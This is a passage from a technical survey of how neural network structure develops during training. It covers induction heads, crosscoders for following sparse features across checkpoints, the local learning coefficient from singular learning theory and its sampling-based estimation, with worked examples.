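Nobody has established how much of what a large language model learns is learned in sudden steps. Olsson and colleagues saw only one such irregularity in their loss curves, the induction bump. Researchers have observed grokking almost exclusively on narrow tasks such as arithmetic. Language model training usually differs from these experiments in the amount of data, the strength of weight decay and the number of passes over the data, and Barez and colleagues caution that no one has shown the numerical results carry over.

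The timing of changes seems fairly reproducible. Van der Wal and colleagues (2025) compared training runs with different random seeds and found that capabilities generally emerged at similar stages, though a few runs differed substantially. Zucchet and colleagues (2025) found a delay similar to the one in grokking. Attention circuits for recalling facts formed while performance was on a plateau, and performance then improved rapidly.

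Induction heads also appear in larger models, but their role can change. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second kind of induction head that copies whole words or phrases by meaning. When they ablated the token-copying heads, models paraphrased text instead of copying it exactly.

*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) compared induction heads with *function-vector heads* in models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Function-vector heads carry information about the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. Some heads began as induction heads and later became function-vector heads, which came to matter more than induction heads for learning a task from a few examples. Olsson and colleagues had measured how much context lowers the loss on ordinary text, which depends more on repetition, so the two sets of results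 don't directly contradict each other.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) reports an even larger shift in OLMo-2-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. The direct contribution of heads that favour copying peaked at 0.71 (in the same units as the loss) after 9 billion training tokens and had fallen below 0.10 by 336 billion. An explanation based on a checkpoint just after the sudden change would therefore overstate these heads' role in the finished model. They did remain active even when other heads had more influence on the answer, since ablating them had as large an effect after 1,049 billion tokens as after 168 billion.

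Predicting such changes is harder than finding them in saved checkpoints. Barez and colleagues note that nearly all the evidence that internal changes precede changes in behaviour is retrospective. One exception is *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025), which derives how long an induction head takes to form in a modified transformer on a minimal task. The time grows with the square of the context length. Testing such a rule on the largest commercial models would require their intermediate checkpoints, which Saphra says companies rarely share, even with researchers who have some access to a model's internals.

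## Following features from checkpoint to checkpoint

Researchers can follow an attention head through training by its position in the network, which stays the same. They can't follow sparse features this way, because autoencoders trained on different checkpoints produce separate dictionaries, and feature 2,208 in one has no connection with feature 2,208 in another. Before researchers can say that a feature appeared at step 1,000 or survived to the end of training, they have to decide when directions at two checkpoints count as the same feature.

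Properties that have names are usually easy to follow across checkpoints, because a researcher can train a new probe for "striped" at each one and compare the accuracies. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) similarly uses autoencoders to follow named categories across checkpoints, layers and model sizes. For unnamed features, researchers need another way to decide whether features at two checkpoints are the same, and the obvious tests can disagree. Suppose a model represents plural nouns along (1, 0) at one checkpoint and along (0, 1) at a later one. The directions have a cosine similarity of 0, which suggests two different features, even though the same inputs activate both.

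### Ways to match features

The simplest method is to train one dictionary at a reference checkpoint and apply it to all the others. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) use this as half of their method in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They record a feature's value on thousands of images at the reference checkpoint, apply the same encoder at another checkpoint, and compute the rank correlation between the two sets of values. A high correlation means that the reference encoder still works for that feature. If the correlation is low, the feature may have vanished or may only have rotated, as in the plural-noun example.

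The other half of their method trains a separate autoencoder for each checkpoint and looks for the feature whose values correlate best with those of the original feature. This comparison still works if the feature's direction rotates between checkpoints, but it requires both autoencoders to have learned the feature. Even two autoencoders trained on the same activations often learn different features.

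Splitting also lowers the score. Suppose a "dog" feature is active with the same value on 100 of 1,000 images, and a later dictionary has two features that each cover a different 50. The original's correlation with either one is only 0.69, although the two together match it exactly. If the narrow features come first and merge later, each has a correlation of 0.69 with the merged feature. A single narrow feature that broadened to cover all 100 images would get the same score.

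Järve and colleagues take the larger of the two scores, so a feature that fails only one test isn't counted as lost. But a feature will still seem to have vanished if it has rotated and the second autoencoder didn't learn it.

A *crosscoder* avoids matching by training one dictionary for all the checkpoints together. For each token, it takes the activation hᶜ from every checkpoint c, computes one shared list of feature values z, and rebuilds each activation with that checkpoint's own directions:

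z = ReLU(Σ_c Wₑᶜhᶜ + bₑ), ĥᶜ = Dᶜz + bᶜ.

Training minimises

Σ_c ‖hᶜ − ĥᶜ‖² + λ Σ_c Σᵢ zᵢ‖dᵢᶜ‖,

where dᵢᶜ is column i of Dᶜ, the direction of feature i at checkpoint c. In the plural noun example, one feature can have the direction (1, 0) at the first checkpoint and (0, 1) at the second. If its value is 2, it rebuilds the activations (2, 0) and (0, 2), and it keeps its number even though its direction has turned by 90 degrees.

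Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, argue that training discourages a crosscoder from giving two unrelated features the same index, because the features would be active on different inputs and each would add noise when the other was present. Giving one feature two indices would waste space in the dictionary, though they found some such splits among very active features. They also cite their interpretability evaluation as evidence that features are not misaligned, but this evidence is weak because partly random dictionaries can also score well.

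The argument depends on every checkpoint processing the same text. *CHRONOLENS* (Bhatia, Schlenker and colleagues, 2026) instead trained crosscoders across languages and historical periods, using sentences matched only by length. When the sentences are unrelated, a shared feature number is much weaker evidence that the features mean the same thing.

*Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses another method to follow a language model as it becomes a vision-language model. It retrains the dictionary at each stage from the previous stage's weights, which helps keep the numbering aligned. The paper objects that a crosscoder's single shared decoder would average away rotations. This objection doesn't apply to the crosscoders described here, which have a separate decoder for each checkpoint.

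### What a decoder norm shows

The length of dᵢᶜ, called the *decoder norm*, indicates how strongly feature i is present at checkpoint c. If the feature doesn't help rebuild the activations there, the penalty pushes its norm towards zero. For two checkpoints, the *relative decoder norm* is the second norm divided by the sum of both. Norms of 0.25 and 0.75 give 0.75, and a feature that exists only at the second checkpoint has a value of 1.

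*Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains that only the shape of a feature's norm curve is meaningful. Halving the feature's values on all inputs and doubling its norm at every checkpoint leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so a feature with a norm of 2 isn't necessarily stronger than one with a norm of 1. Norms can also rise because everything the crosscoder reconstructs grows during training, so He and colleagues first rescale each checkpoint's data.

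The shrinkage from a sparsity penalty can also distort the shape. With λ = 0.2, the penalty takes 0.1 off each contribution, as it did for a single autoencoder. If a feature's true contributions have length 0.1 at an early checkpoint and 1 at a late one, the crosscoder gives 0 and 0.9. The feature then seems absent at the early checkpoint, where it was only weak, so a researcher would date its origin too late. In 2025, Minder and colleagues studied such artefacts in crosscoders that compare a base model with its chat version. The penalty that He and colleagues use levels off for large contributions, so it avoids shrinking strong ones but still penalises weak ones.

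A basic crosscoder shares one list of values across checkpoints, so the same inputs activate a feature at every checkpoint. This also makes gradual changes in a feature hard to follow. If a detector for the word "man" slowly widens until it responds to all singular nouns, the crosscoder has to represent it with one feature that fades and another that grows, and the widening looks like a replacement.

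### From word endings to grammar

In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints from Pythia-1B, OLMo-1B and the multilingual BLOOM-1B. Each crosscoder had 16,384 features and took activations from the middle layer. The task was subject-verb agreement, such as choosing "is" or "are". Pythia's accuracy rose from near 50% after 128 million training tokens to above 90% after 4 billion, then levelled off. One triplet consisted of the Pythia checkpoints at 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens.

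A feature's *indirect effect* is the change in

log p(wrong verb) − log p(right verb)

when an experimenter sets the feature to zero. Bayazit and colleagues estimate it with integrated gradients. They then divide the absolute effect at each checkpoint by the sum over all three, which gives the *relative indirect effect*. Effects of 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2 become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The absolute values hide the sign, so a feature that helped at one checkpoint and did equal harm at another would count as shared. The table gives examples from Pythia.

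| The feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The word piece "-ans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| "Woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Nouns formed from verbs | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The last two features mattered mainly at the final checkpoint, so the model kept reorganising while its accuracy stayed flat. Bayazit and colleagues describe a general shift from detectors of particular word pieces to detectors of grammatical categories. They based this on their own descriptions of the ten most important features at each checkpoint. They wrote the descriptions without seeing the relative effects, which reduces the risk of bias.

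Some features don't follow the trend. Newline detectors were among the features specific to Pythia's final checkpoint. In OLMo, a feature for nouns formed from verbs mattered only at the earliest of three checkpoints, whereas in Pythia it came late. The "woman" feature lost most of its importance and then regained some. Its role may really have changed, or another feature in the dictionary may have filled that role at 4 billion tokens.

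In BLOOM, many early features worked in only one language, such as a detector for main verbs in English. By 341 billion tokens, the languages written in Latin script shared more of their most important features. Hindi and Arabic shared fewer, and most of Hindi's overlap with other languages came from detectors of punctuation and brackets. One exception to the trend toward shared features was a detector for plural nouns, which covered six languages but mattered mostly at the earliest checkpoint.

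Bayazit and colleagues checked the relative indirect effects by ablating the top features one at a time and comparing the damage at different checkpoints. In Pythia, the rank correlation with the measured damage averaged 0.945 for relative indirect effects and 0.787 for relative decoder norms. This tests the estimate more than the features, since the relative indirect effect is itself an estimate of ablation damage. It also can't detect a feature that the penalty wrongly removed from a checkpoint, because ablating a feature with a norm of zero changes nothing.

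The reconstructions also left out a good deal. Replacing the final checkpoint's activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions raised the loss by 0.54, which typically divides the probability of the correct token by about 1.7. The same replacement at the 1-billion-token checkpoint raised the loss by only 0.03.

### A turning point near step 1,000

Ge and colleagues used one crosscoder to follow features across 32 checkpoints of Pythia-160M and another for Pythia-6.9B. Some features were already present in the randomly initialized network, weakened and recovered around step 128, then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. Some grew abruptly and others slowly.

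Most features that formed during training lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints. This share differs from the share of training time because the checkpoints are unevenly spaced, with 20 of the 32 in the first 7% of training. A feature that appears at step 1,000 and survives to the end is present at 21 of the 32 checkpoints, or 66%. Lifetimes above 60% therefore mean that features typically survived for most of the training that remained after they formed.

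The features' directions before step 1,000 were nearly perpendicular to their directions just after it, and from then on they rotated more slowly. A fixed dictionary from before step 1,000 would miss almost all of them. But most of these features only began to form around that step, so their earlier norms were small and their earlier directions poorly determined, and some of the apparent rotation may be noise.

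More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features, and the ratings correlated with peak time at 0.31, which accounts for only about 10% of the variation. Features that respond to the previous token appeared around steps 1,000–5,000, and induction features mostly at steps 10,000–100,000, or roughly 20 to 200 billion tokens. Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form much earlier. This may be because the models differ, but the late features may also be refinements of a mechanism that already worked.

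Two other papers found rapid change at about the same point in training. *Features have life history. And we should care* (2026) found that features in Pythia-160M and 410M emerged, died and reorganised about 40 times faster in the first 1% of training than afterwards. By the end of that first 1%, a group of about 50 lasting features was largely fixed, and ablating this group did far more damage than ablating the same number of other features.

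He et al. applied a crosscoder to the rows of the output matrix instead of to activations. In three sizes of Pythia, the matrix reorganised most between training steps 512 and 1,600. They combined six measures of change, such as the rotation of directions, and compared the result with versions in which they had shifted each measure independently in time. The shifts preserve each measure's peaks, so the comparison tests whether the peaks coincide more often than they would by chance.

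The results that agree aren't fully independent, because Pythia models share their training data and a learning rate that rises to its maximum over the first 1,430 steps. This schedule could partly explain the timing. He and colleagues also found an early peak in OLMo-2-7B, within the first few percent of training.

Changes in the output matrix during training make it harder to date a feature from the model's answers. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 ranked "is" above "are". Applying the final checkpoint's output matrix to the same activation reversed the order. Bayazit and colleagues' checkpoint at 1 billion tokens falls at about step 500, just as the output matrix begins to reorganise. A feature that gained influence after that point may itself be unchanged, because the model may only have learned to express what the feature already encoded.

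### Features that change layers

Järve and colleagues followed features across layers and epochs in a small 12-layer vision transformer. They trained one copy on ImageNet's 1,000 classes and another on Mixed 10, a set of ten broader classes, for 300 epochs each. They applied an autoencoder with 960 features to the class token at each layer and sampled epoch.

Each feature's centre is a weighted average of layer numbers, taken over the layers where its similarity score is more than half of its best score away from the reference point. If a feature is equally detectable in layers 7, 8 and 9 soon after it appears and in layers 5 and 6 at the end, its centre moves from 8 to 5.5, a drift of −2.5. A feature *migrates* if it drifts by more than one layer and isn't spread over many layers.

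Features migrated mostly early in training. At most 4% moved towards deeper layers at any reference point. Movement towards earlier layers was more common, and the average drift reached about −2.5 layers where it was strongest. Features in deep layers settled sooner and more firmly than those in shallow layers. The pattern was broadly similar for both datasets, but the features that moved towards earlier layers were mostly early-layer features on ImageNet and later-layer features on Mixed 10.

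"Migration" here means a change in where a feature is most detectable. If a feature is detectable in layers 8 to 11 and later in layers 4 to 11, its centre moves from 9.5 to 7.5, although it is still present in all the layers where it started. The count of migrating features excludes widely spread ones like this, but the average drift may include them. A feature could also seem to move because the autoencoder for an early layer learned it at one epoch and missed it at another.

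The similarity threshold is relative, so even a feature with no good match anywhere gets a trajectory. With Mixed 10's 2,700 test images, the best match among 960 unrelated features would typically reach a correlation of about 0.06 by chance. Shuffling the images in one of the two lists would measure this noise level directly.

Among the features whose movements Järve and colleagues examined in detail, the share specific to one class also rose, from 8% at epoch 1 (70 of 825) to 33% at epoch 300 (461 of 1,406). Whether a feature was class-specific didn't predict how it moved. These results come from one training run per dataset and only from class tokens, and features in the patches might settle in a different order.

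### Controls for false changes

A *null crosscoder* compares two identical models, so any feature it assigns to only one of them is an artefact. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), which introduces a crosscoder for finding the effects of narrow fine-tuning, ran this test on two copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and found no spurious differences. The test can detect asymmetries that come from the crosscoder's random starting weights, but not the shrinkage described above, because each feature has the same strength in both models. With λ = 0.2, two contributions of 1 both shrink to 0.9, and the relative norm stays at 0.5.

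To test for shrinkage, a researcher can keep the feature values fixed and refit the directions without the penalty. In the earlier example, this would bring the early contribution back from 0 to 0.1. A second null test could pair activations from different texts, so a feature with a large norm at both checkpoints couldn't reflect a shared response to the input.

Identifying features that a dictionary failed to learn requires repeated training with different random seeds. If one run finds a feature at a checkpoint and another misses it, its absence from the second run is not evidence that the model lacked it. Järve and colleagues acknowledge that stronger claims about their vision transformer would need such repeats. Training and comparing a single set of autoencoders for ImageNet took about 192 hours on one H200 graphics processor, even though their model is far smaller than those in common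 use.

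## Degeneracy of the loss and the local learning coefficient

Following individual features through training takes a large dictionary and several controls. A researcher who only wants to know when a model reorganises might prefer a single number per checkpoint. The loss is one such number, but it can miss the change. In grokking, the circuit formed over thousands of epochs before the test loss dropped. The *local learning coefficient* (LLC) is another, and it depends on how freely the weights can change without increasing the loss. It comes from *singular learning theory*, the branch of statistics behind the narrow programme of developmental interpretability.

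### Weight changes that leave the loss unchanged

Suppose a network multiplies its input by two weights, a and b, and the correct output equals the input. The network is right whenever ab = 1, so (1, 1), (2, 0.5) and (4, 0.25) all give the same loss. The loss is *degenerate* at these weights, which means some small changes to the weights leave it unchanged. The data determine only the product of the two weights. Large networks have many such degeneracies. For example, if a hidden unit's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can take any value without changing the loss.

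Counting weights therefore exaggerates how complex a solution is. Subtracting the flat directions isn't enough either, because the loss can rise extremely slowly in a direction without being flat. The LLC handles both cases by measuring how fast the set of good weights shrinks as the standard for "good" becomes stricter. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights near a minimum whose loss is within ε of the lowest value. As ε approaches zero,

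V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1),

where λ is the LLC and c is a constant. The number m, called the multiplicity, is 1 in simple cases, and the logarithm then disappears.

For the loss w², the good weights lie between −√ε and √ε, a range of length 2√ε. The LLC is the exponent of ε, here ½. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shortens the range from 0.2 to 0.02. For w⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so the LLC is ¼, and the same reduction in ε shortens the range only from 0.63 to 0.2. The table gives more exact values, several of them from *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024).

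| Loss near the minimum | Weights | LLC |
|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | ½ |
| 9w² | 1 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 1 | ¼ |
| (ab − 1)² | 2 | ½ |
| w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ | 2 | ½ |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 2 | ¼ |
| w₁² + w₂² + w₃² | 3 | 1½ |
| w₁² + w₂², with w₃ unused | 3 | 1 |

Without degeneracy, the LLC is half the number of weights. Twice the LLC is therefore a kind of effective parameter count, in which a quartic direction counts as half a parameter and an unused direction counts as zero. The functions w² and 9w² have the same LLC although the second has nine times the curvature, so the LLC doesn't measure curvature. Curvature doesn't determine the LLC either, since all second derivatives of w₁⁴ + w₂⁴ and w₁²w₂⁴ are zero at the origin, yet their LLCs differ.

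### How more data changes the preferred solution

The idealised Bayesian learner described earlier gives each region of weights a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's *free energy*. Sumio Watanabe, who developed singular learning theory, showed that for a large number of examples n,

F ≈ nL + λ log n,

where L is the loss at the best weights in the region and λ is the LLC there. The formula leaves out smaller terms. A region with a low free energy is either accurate or simple, and accuracy matters more as n grows, because n grows faster than log n.

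Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and an LLC of 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and an LLC of 30.

| Examples | F, simpler solution | F, more accurate solution | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 569.1 | 697.2 | Overwhelmingly for the simpler |
| 19,000 | 9,598.5 | 9,605.6 | 1,100 to 1 for the simpler |
| 20,000 | 10,099.0 | 10,097.1 | 7 to 1 for the more accurate |
| 21,000 | 10,599.5 | 10,588.6 | 57,000 to 1 for the more accurate |

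The posterior switches from favoring one solution to favoring the other at about 19,800 examples, and 10% more data is enough to shift nearly all of the posterior probability from the first to the second. This is a phase transition in the Bayesian sense described earlier. Including the smaller terms would move the crossing point, but the change would still be abrupt.

### Estimating the LLC by sampling

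Nobody can measure a volume directly in a space with millions of dimensions. Edmund Lau and colleagues proposed an estimator that instead draws random weights near a checkpoint w* and measures how much worse they perform:

estimate = nβ · (average loss of the draws − loss at w*).

The probability of drawing the weights w is proportional to

exp(−nβL(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

The setting nβ determines how strongly the draws favour a low loss, and γ determines how strongly they stay near the checkpoint.

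An example with a single weight w shows why this works. If the loss is ½μw² and γ is zero, the draws have an average loss of 1/(2nβ), so the estimate is ½ for any curvature μ. On a steeper curve, the draws stay closer to the minimum and have the same average loss. For a loss of w⁴, the average is 1/(4nβ) and the estimate is ¼.

Curvature comes back in when γ isn't zero. The estimate for the quadratic loss is then

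½ · nβμ / (nβμ + γ).

With nβ = 20 and γ = 100, a direction with μ = 500 gives 0.495, close to the correct ½. A direction with μ = 5 gives 0.25, the value for a quartic direction.

Researchers usually produce the draws by *stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics* (SGLD), a random walk that starts at the checkpoint. Each step changes the weights by

−(η/2)[nβ∇L(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √η · noise,

where η is the step size and the gradient comes from a small batch of data. Hoogland and colleagues describe three ways in which this goes wrong. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate explodes. If η is too small, the walk ends before the estimate has settled. If γ is too small, the walk escapes to a better solution elsewhere. Settings that work at the end of training can also fail at earlier checkpoints.

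For a language model with 3 million weights, running 20 walks of 200 steps at every checkpoint took about 200 hours on an A100 graphics processor. The walks used the same random noise at each checkpoint to make the resulting curve smoother.

### Stages in two small transformers

The language model had two attention layers and no MLPs. Hoogland and colleagues also trained a regression transformer with about 50,000 weights. Each input is a sequence of pairs (x, y), where y is t·x plus noise, and the model predicts y for a new x. The hidden vector t differs between sequences, so the model must infer it from the context.

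They placed a stage boundary wherever the LLC curve levelled off, then looked for changes in structure and behaviour within each stage. LM stands for the language model and LR for the regression model.

| Stage | Steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | Predicts each token from the one before it |
| LM2 | 900–6,500 | Learns common three- and four-token sequences and starts to use position |
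| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads begin to form; LLC falls |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning begins |
| LM5 | From 17,000 | None found |
| LR1 | 0–1,000 | Predicts zero, the best guess without context |
| LR2 | 1,000–40,000 | Learns to infer t from context |
| LR3 and LR4 | 40,000–320,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs; LLC falls |
| LR5 | From 320,000 | None found |

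Runs with other random seeds gave similar divisions. In the regression model, statistics based on second derivatives didn't show clear boundaries, which suggests that the LLC estimate adds information there. Unlike the progress measures for modular addition, the LLC estimate doesn't require knowing the network's algorithm in advance, but researchers still have to find out what changed.

The match between stages and behaviour is weaker evidence than the table suggests. Hoogland and colleagues looked for changes that matched boundaries they had already drawn. They had many measures to choose from, and something changes in almost any long stretch of training. Repeating the comparison with randomly placed boundaries would show how much agreement to expect by chance. The experiments are observational, despite the word "drives" in the title, and Hoogland and colleagues leave the causal question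 to future work.

The most surprising stages are those in which the LLC falls, because the model becomes simpler. During LR3 and LR4, many weights in the last rescaling step before the output went to zero. The model's prediction then depended on only a handful of dimensions, so changes to many other weights no longer affected it. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall. They don't have a comparable explanation for LM3, though they suggest that interactions between heads may play a role.

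### One attention head at a time

An LLC for the whole model can't show which part of it changed. At ICLR 2025, George Wang, Hoogland and colleagues presented *refined* LLCs. A weight-refined LLC is estimated by varying only the weights of one part, such as an attention head, and a data-refined LLC uses the loss on a chosen kind of data. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) report in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* that weight-refined LLCs distinguished attention heads with different roles in models with known mechanisms.

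Refined LLCs don't necessarily add up to the LLC of the whole model. For the loss (u + v)², each weight alone has an LLC of ½, and the two together also have an LLC of ½, because the loss depends only on their sum.

Redundancy causes a different problem, which Ji and colleagues illustrate with the output a + b − ab at a = b = 1. The output is 1 and stays there if only one weight changes, but it falls to 0 if both are set to zero. The LLC is 0 for each weight by itself and ½ for the pair. Measuring one part at a time would therefore miss this mechanism, just as ablating only one of two redundant copies does.

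### Structure that forms and then disappears

In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied a version of the regression task in which the hidden vector t always comes from a fixed list of M vectors, called tasks. A model can solve this with *ridge regression*, which allows t to be any vector and so also works on new tasks. Alternatively, it can memorise the list and average its entries, giving more weight to those that fit the context better.

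Suppose the list contains only t = 1 and t = −1, the noise has a variance of 0.125, and the context is the single pair x = 1, y = 0.8. Ridge regression estimates t as 0.8/1.125 ≈ 0.71. The memorising solution gives 1.00, because −1 fits far worse. The memorising solution is more accurate for tasks on the list, but its estimate could never converge to a new task such as t = 0.5, however long the context.

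Carroll and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million weights on lists of up to 32,768 tasks, and on an unlimited supply of tasks. Models trained on lists of intermediate length first approached ridge regression and then moved towards the memorising solution. Their loss on new tasks fell and later rose, the reverse of grokking.

The free-energy formula suggests that ridge regression appears first because it is simpler, and later gives way to memorising because memorising is more accurate. Carroll and colleagues report that their LLC estimates support this. Simplicity alone would explain only why ridge regression appears, and accuracy alone would explain only why it fades. With a very long list, memorising gains little because ridge regression is already close to optimal.

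### A test on a billion-parameter model

Urdshals and colleagues applied LLC estimation to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues object that at this scale researchers had no independently identified mechanism to compare the estimates with. To provide one, they studied how Pythia-1B matches brackets. After "( [ ]", for example, the correct closing bracket is ")". Using interventions alone, they identified a circuit made up of 26 of the model's 128 attention heads and 16 MLPs. Removing the directions that encode the open brackets lowered accuracy on closing brackets from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random directions left it near 60%.

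#### When the random walk leaves the model behind

The usual estimator failed on this task. With a step size of 0.00001, 160 steps of noise move each weight by about √(160 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.04, roughly three times the typical size of a weight. None of the 48 walks ended at weights that preserved the model's predictions. At least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative, with a median of −172, although an LLC can't be negative.

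The negative values arise because the checkpoint isn't a minimum of the bracket loss, so the random walk moved to weights with a lower loss, in effect fine-tuning Pythia on brackets. Suppose the loss is ½(w − 0.2)², the checkpoint is at w = 0, and nβ is 100. Without localisation, the draws have an average loss of 0.005, but the loss at the checkpoint is 0.02. The estimate is therefore 100 × (0.005 − 0.02) = −1.5.

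Raising γ doesn't solve the problem. Keeping the weights close enough to the checkpoint would take a γ of about 700,000, and at that strength the loss has almost no influence on where the walk goes.

Ji and colleagues replaced the bracket loss with a measure of how far the predictions move from the checkpoint's own, which makes every checkpoint an exact minimum. They also defined a region in which the predictions hardly change and checked that their draws stayed inside it. This removes the negative estimates, but the result now measures how tightly a part's weights are tied to the model's current predictions, including wrong ones.

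#### Geometry and causal effects

The table gives the rank correlations, at the final checkpoint, between the LLC estimate for each of the 144 parts and how much ablating that part changed the predictions. It covers artificial bracket strings and brackets in natural text, under two ways of scaling the random changes.

| Size of the random changes | Artificial brackets | Natural text |
|---|---|---|
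| In proportion to typical weights | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| The same for every weight | 0.86 | 0.56 |

Ji and colleagues treat the first row as their main result and list the drop to 0.16 as a limitation. The natural text had only 177 closing brackets to score, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings. The second row is more encouraging, but the difference between the rows shows how much the result depends on an arbitrary choice.

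The estimates in the first row also measured almost nothing but curvature. Their ranking correlated at 0.997 with that of the *Fisher trace*, which sums how sharply the predictions respond to changes in each weight. This follows from the formula for a quadratic direction: when nβμ is much smaller than γ, the estimate is roughly ½nβμ/γ, which is proportional to the curvature μ.

At larger nβ, the estimate is closer to a count of constrained directions, as it should be in theory. But it grew about fourfold or more for each tenfold increase in nβ without levelling off, so no setting produced a definite LLC. In a test at a fairly large nβ, the correction for anything beyond curvature was typically about 0.03% of the estimate.

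#### Changes over 154 checkpoints

Changes in a part's Fisher trace between neighbouring checkpoints had a median correlation of 0.51 with changes in its ablation effect, but most of this agreement came from a trend shared by the whole model. When Ji and colleagues replaced each part's ablation curve with the median curve of all parts, the correlation was still 0.50. This makes the correlation weak evidence that the Fisher trace can track an individual mechanism as it forms.

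The count of constrained directions was more specific, with a correlation of 0.40 with a part's own ablation curve and 0.13 with the median curve. For the 26 circuit parts, however, the correlation with their own curves was only 0.09. Such a low correlation is possible because a count can reflect a new constraint but not the strengthening of an existing one. In one of Ji and colleagues' examples, a part multiplies its weight by s, and ablating it has an effect of s²/2. If s grows from 1 to 3, the effect grows from 0.5 to 4.5, but the data still constrain one direction, so the LLC stays at ½.

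The geometry of the loss is therefore still linked to the importance of a model's parts at a billion parameters, at least for one model and one artificial task. Most of that link can be found from curvature, without singular learning theory. The comparison covers separate parts of the model, so we still don't know whether an LLC curve for the whole model could divide Pythia's training into meaningful stages.

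### From Bayesian learning to training runs

Unlike the Bayesian learner, gradient descent starts from one set of weights and moves in small steps, so it may never reach the solution that the free-energy formula favours. Sudden changes don't show that the formula applies, because they can happen without any competition between solutions, as in the S-shaped curve of the two-weight network in the section on sudden changes.

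Hoogland and colleagues accept that the general connection is not understood and use the Bayesian process as an analogy to motivate their method. They rely mainly on a 2023 study by Zhongtian Chen and colleagues, in which small autoencoders switched abruptly between ways of encoding their input under both Bayesian inference and gradient descent. The estimated LLC changed suddenly at these switches. The two processes can therefore behave alike in very small networks.

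The falling LLCs are harder to reconcile with the theory. In the standard transition, a more accurate and more complex solution replaces a simpler one, so the LLC rises. Hoogland and colleagues point out that a lower LLC at the same loss also reduces the free energy. But then, ignoring the smaller terms, the simpler solution has lower free energy for any amount of data, so the formula can't explain why the network reached the more complex one first. They call a full account of these stages an open problem.

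The theory also defines the LLC only at local minima, and most checkpoints aren't minima. Hoogland and colleagues reply that the estimator recovered the right value for a nearby minimum in Lau and colleagues' tests on trained weights, and that it gave stable results throughout their own training runs when γ was large enough. Stability is a weak defence, because a large γ steadies the estimate partly by reducing the influence of the loss. The negative estimates for Pythia are a more extreme case than usual because they use a loss on brackets, and a checkpoint should be much further from a minimum of that loss than from a minimum of its training loss. The weights would move far with either loss, because the movement came mostly from the noise.

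The dependence on settings matters less if researchers only compare estimates made in the same way. Ji and colleagues found that doubling or halving nβ or the typical size of the random changes left the ranking of 18 parts almost unchanged, with correlations of at least 0.975. An estimate is also arguably more useful than the exact LLC. For the loss 0.0001w² + w⁴, the exact LLC is ½, but the quadratic term dominates only when the loss is below about 10⁻⁸. At any practical tolerance the loss behaves like w⁴, and an estimate of ¼ describes it better. On this view, the estimate is an effective number of constraints at a chosen scale, and researchers should report both.

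Even a comparison under fixed settings can mislead if the random walk ruins the model's performance. The draws then have about the same loss at every checkpoint, so subtracting the checkpoint's loss produces an upside-down loss curve. With very weak localisation, Ji and colleagues' estimates for the whole of Pythia-1B correlated at 0.99 with the negative of the loss across the 154 checkpoints. This effect can't explain the falls in LR3 and LR4. The regression model was still improving on typical sequences in those stages, so an upside-down loss curve would have risen.

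## How a model's parts respond to changes in its data

An LLC estimate for an attention head measures how tightly the data constrain the head's weights, but it doesn't show which data are responsible. A *susceptibility* is the rate at which an average over the local posterior, such as this estimate, changes when the data distribution shifts slightly. If adding legal text to the training data would change the estimate a lot but adding code would hardly change it, the head is probably more involved in predicting legal text than code.

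In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) took the idea of susceptibility from physics, where magnetic susceptibility is how much a material's magnetisation changes per unit change in an external magnetic field.

### From a derivative to a covariance

Let L be the loss on the training data and L′ the loss on some other data. Replacing a share h of the training data with the other data changes the loss to L + hΔL, where ΔL = L′ − L. The random walk around a checkpoint draws weights with a probability that falls exponentially with nβ times the loss, so the shift multiplies the probability of each draw by exp(−nβhΔL). For any quantity φ that depends on the weights, called an *observable*, the new average is

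⟨φ⟩ₕ = ⟨φ · exp(−nβhΔL)⟩ / ⟨exp(−nβhΔL)⟩,

where plain brackets mean an average over the original draws. Differentiating at h = 0 gives

−nβ(⟨φΔL⟩ − ⟨φ⟩⟨ΔL⟩) = −nβ · Cov(φ, ΔL).

Suppose two draws are equally likely. The observable is 1 for the first and −1 for the second, and ΔL is 0.2 for the first and −0.2 for the second. Both quantities average zero and their product is 0.2 on each draw, so their covariance is 0.2. With nβ = 10, the derivative is −10 × 0.2 = −2. Baker and colleagues divide by nβ, which gives −0.2.

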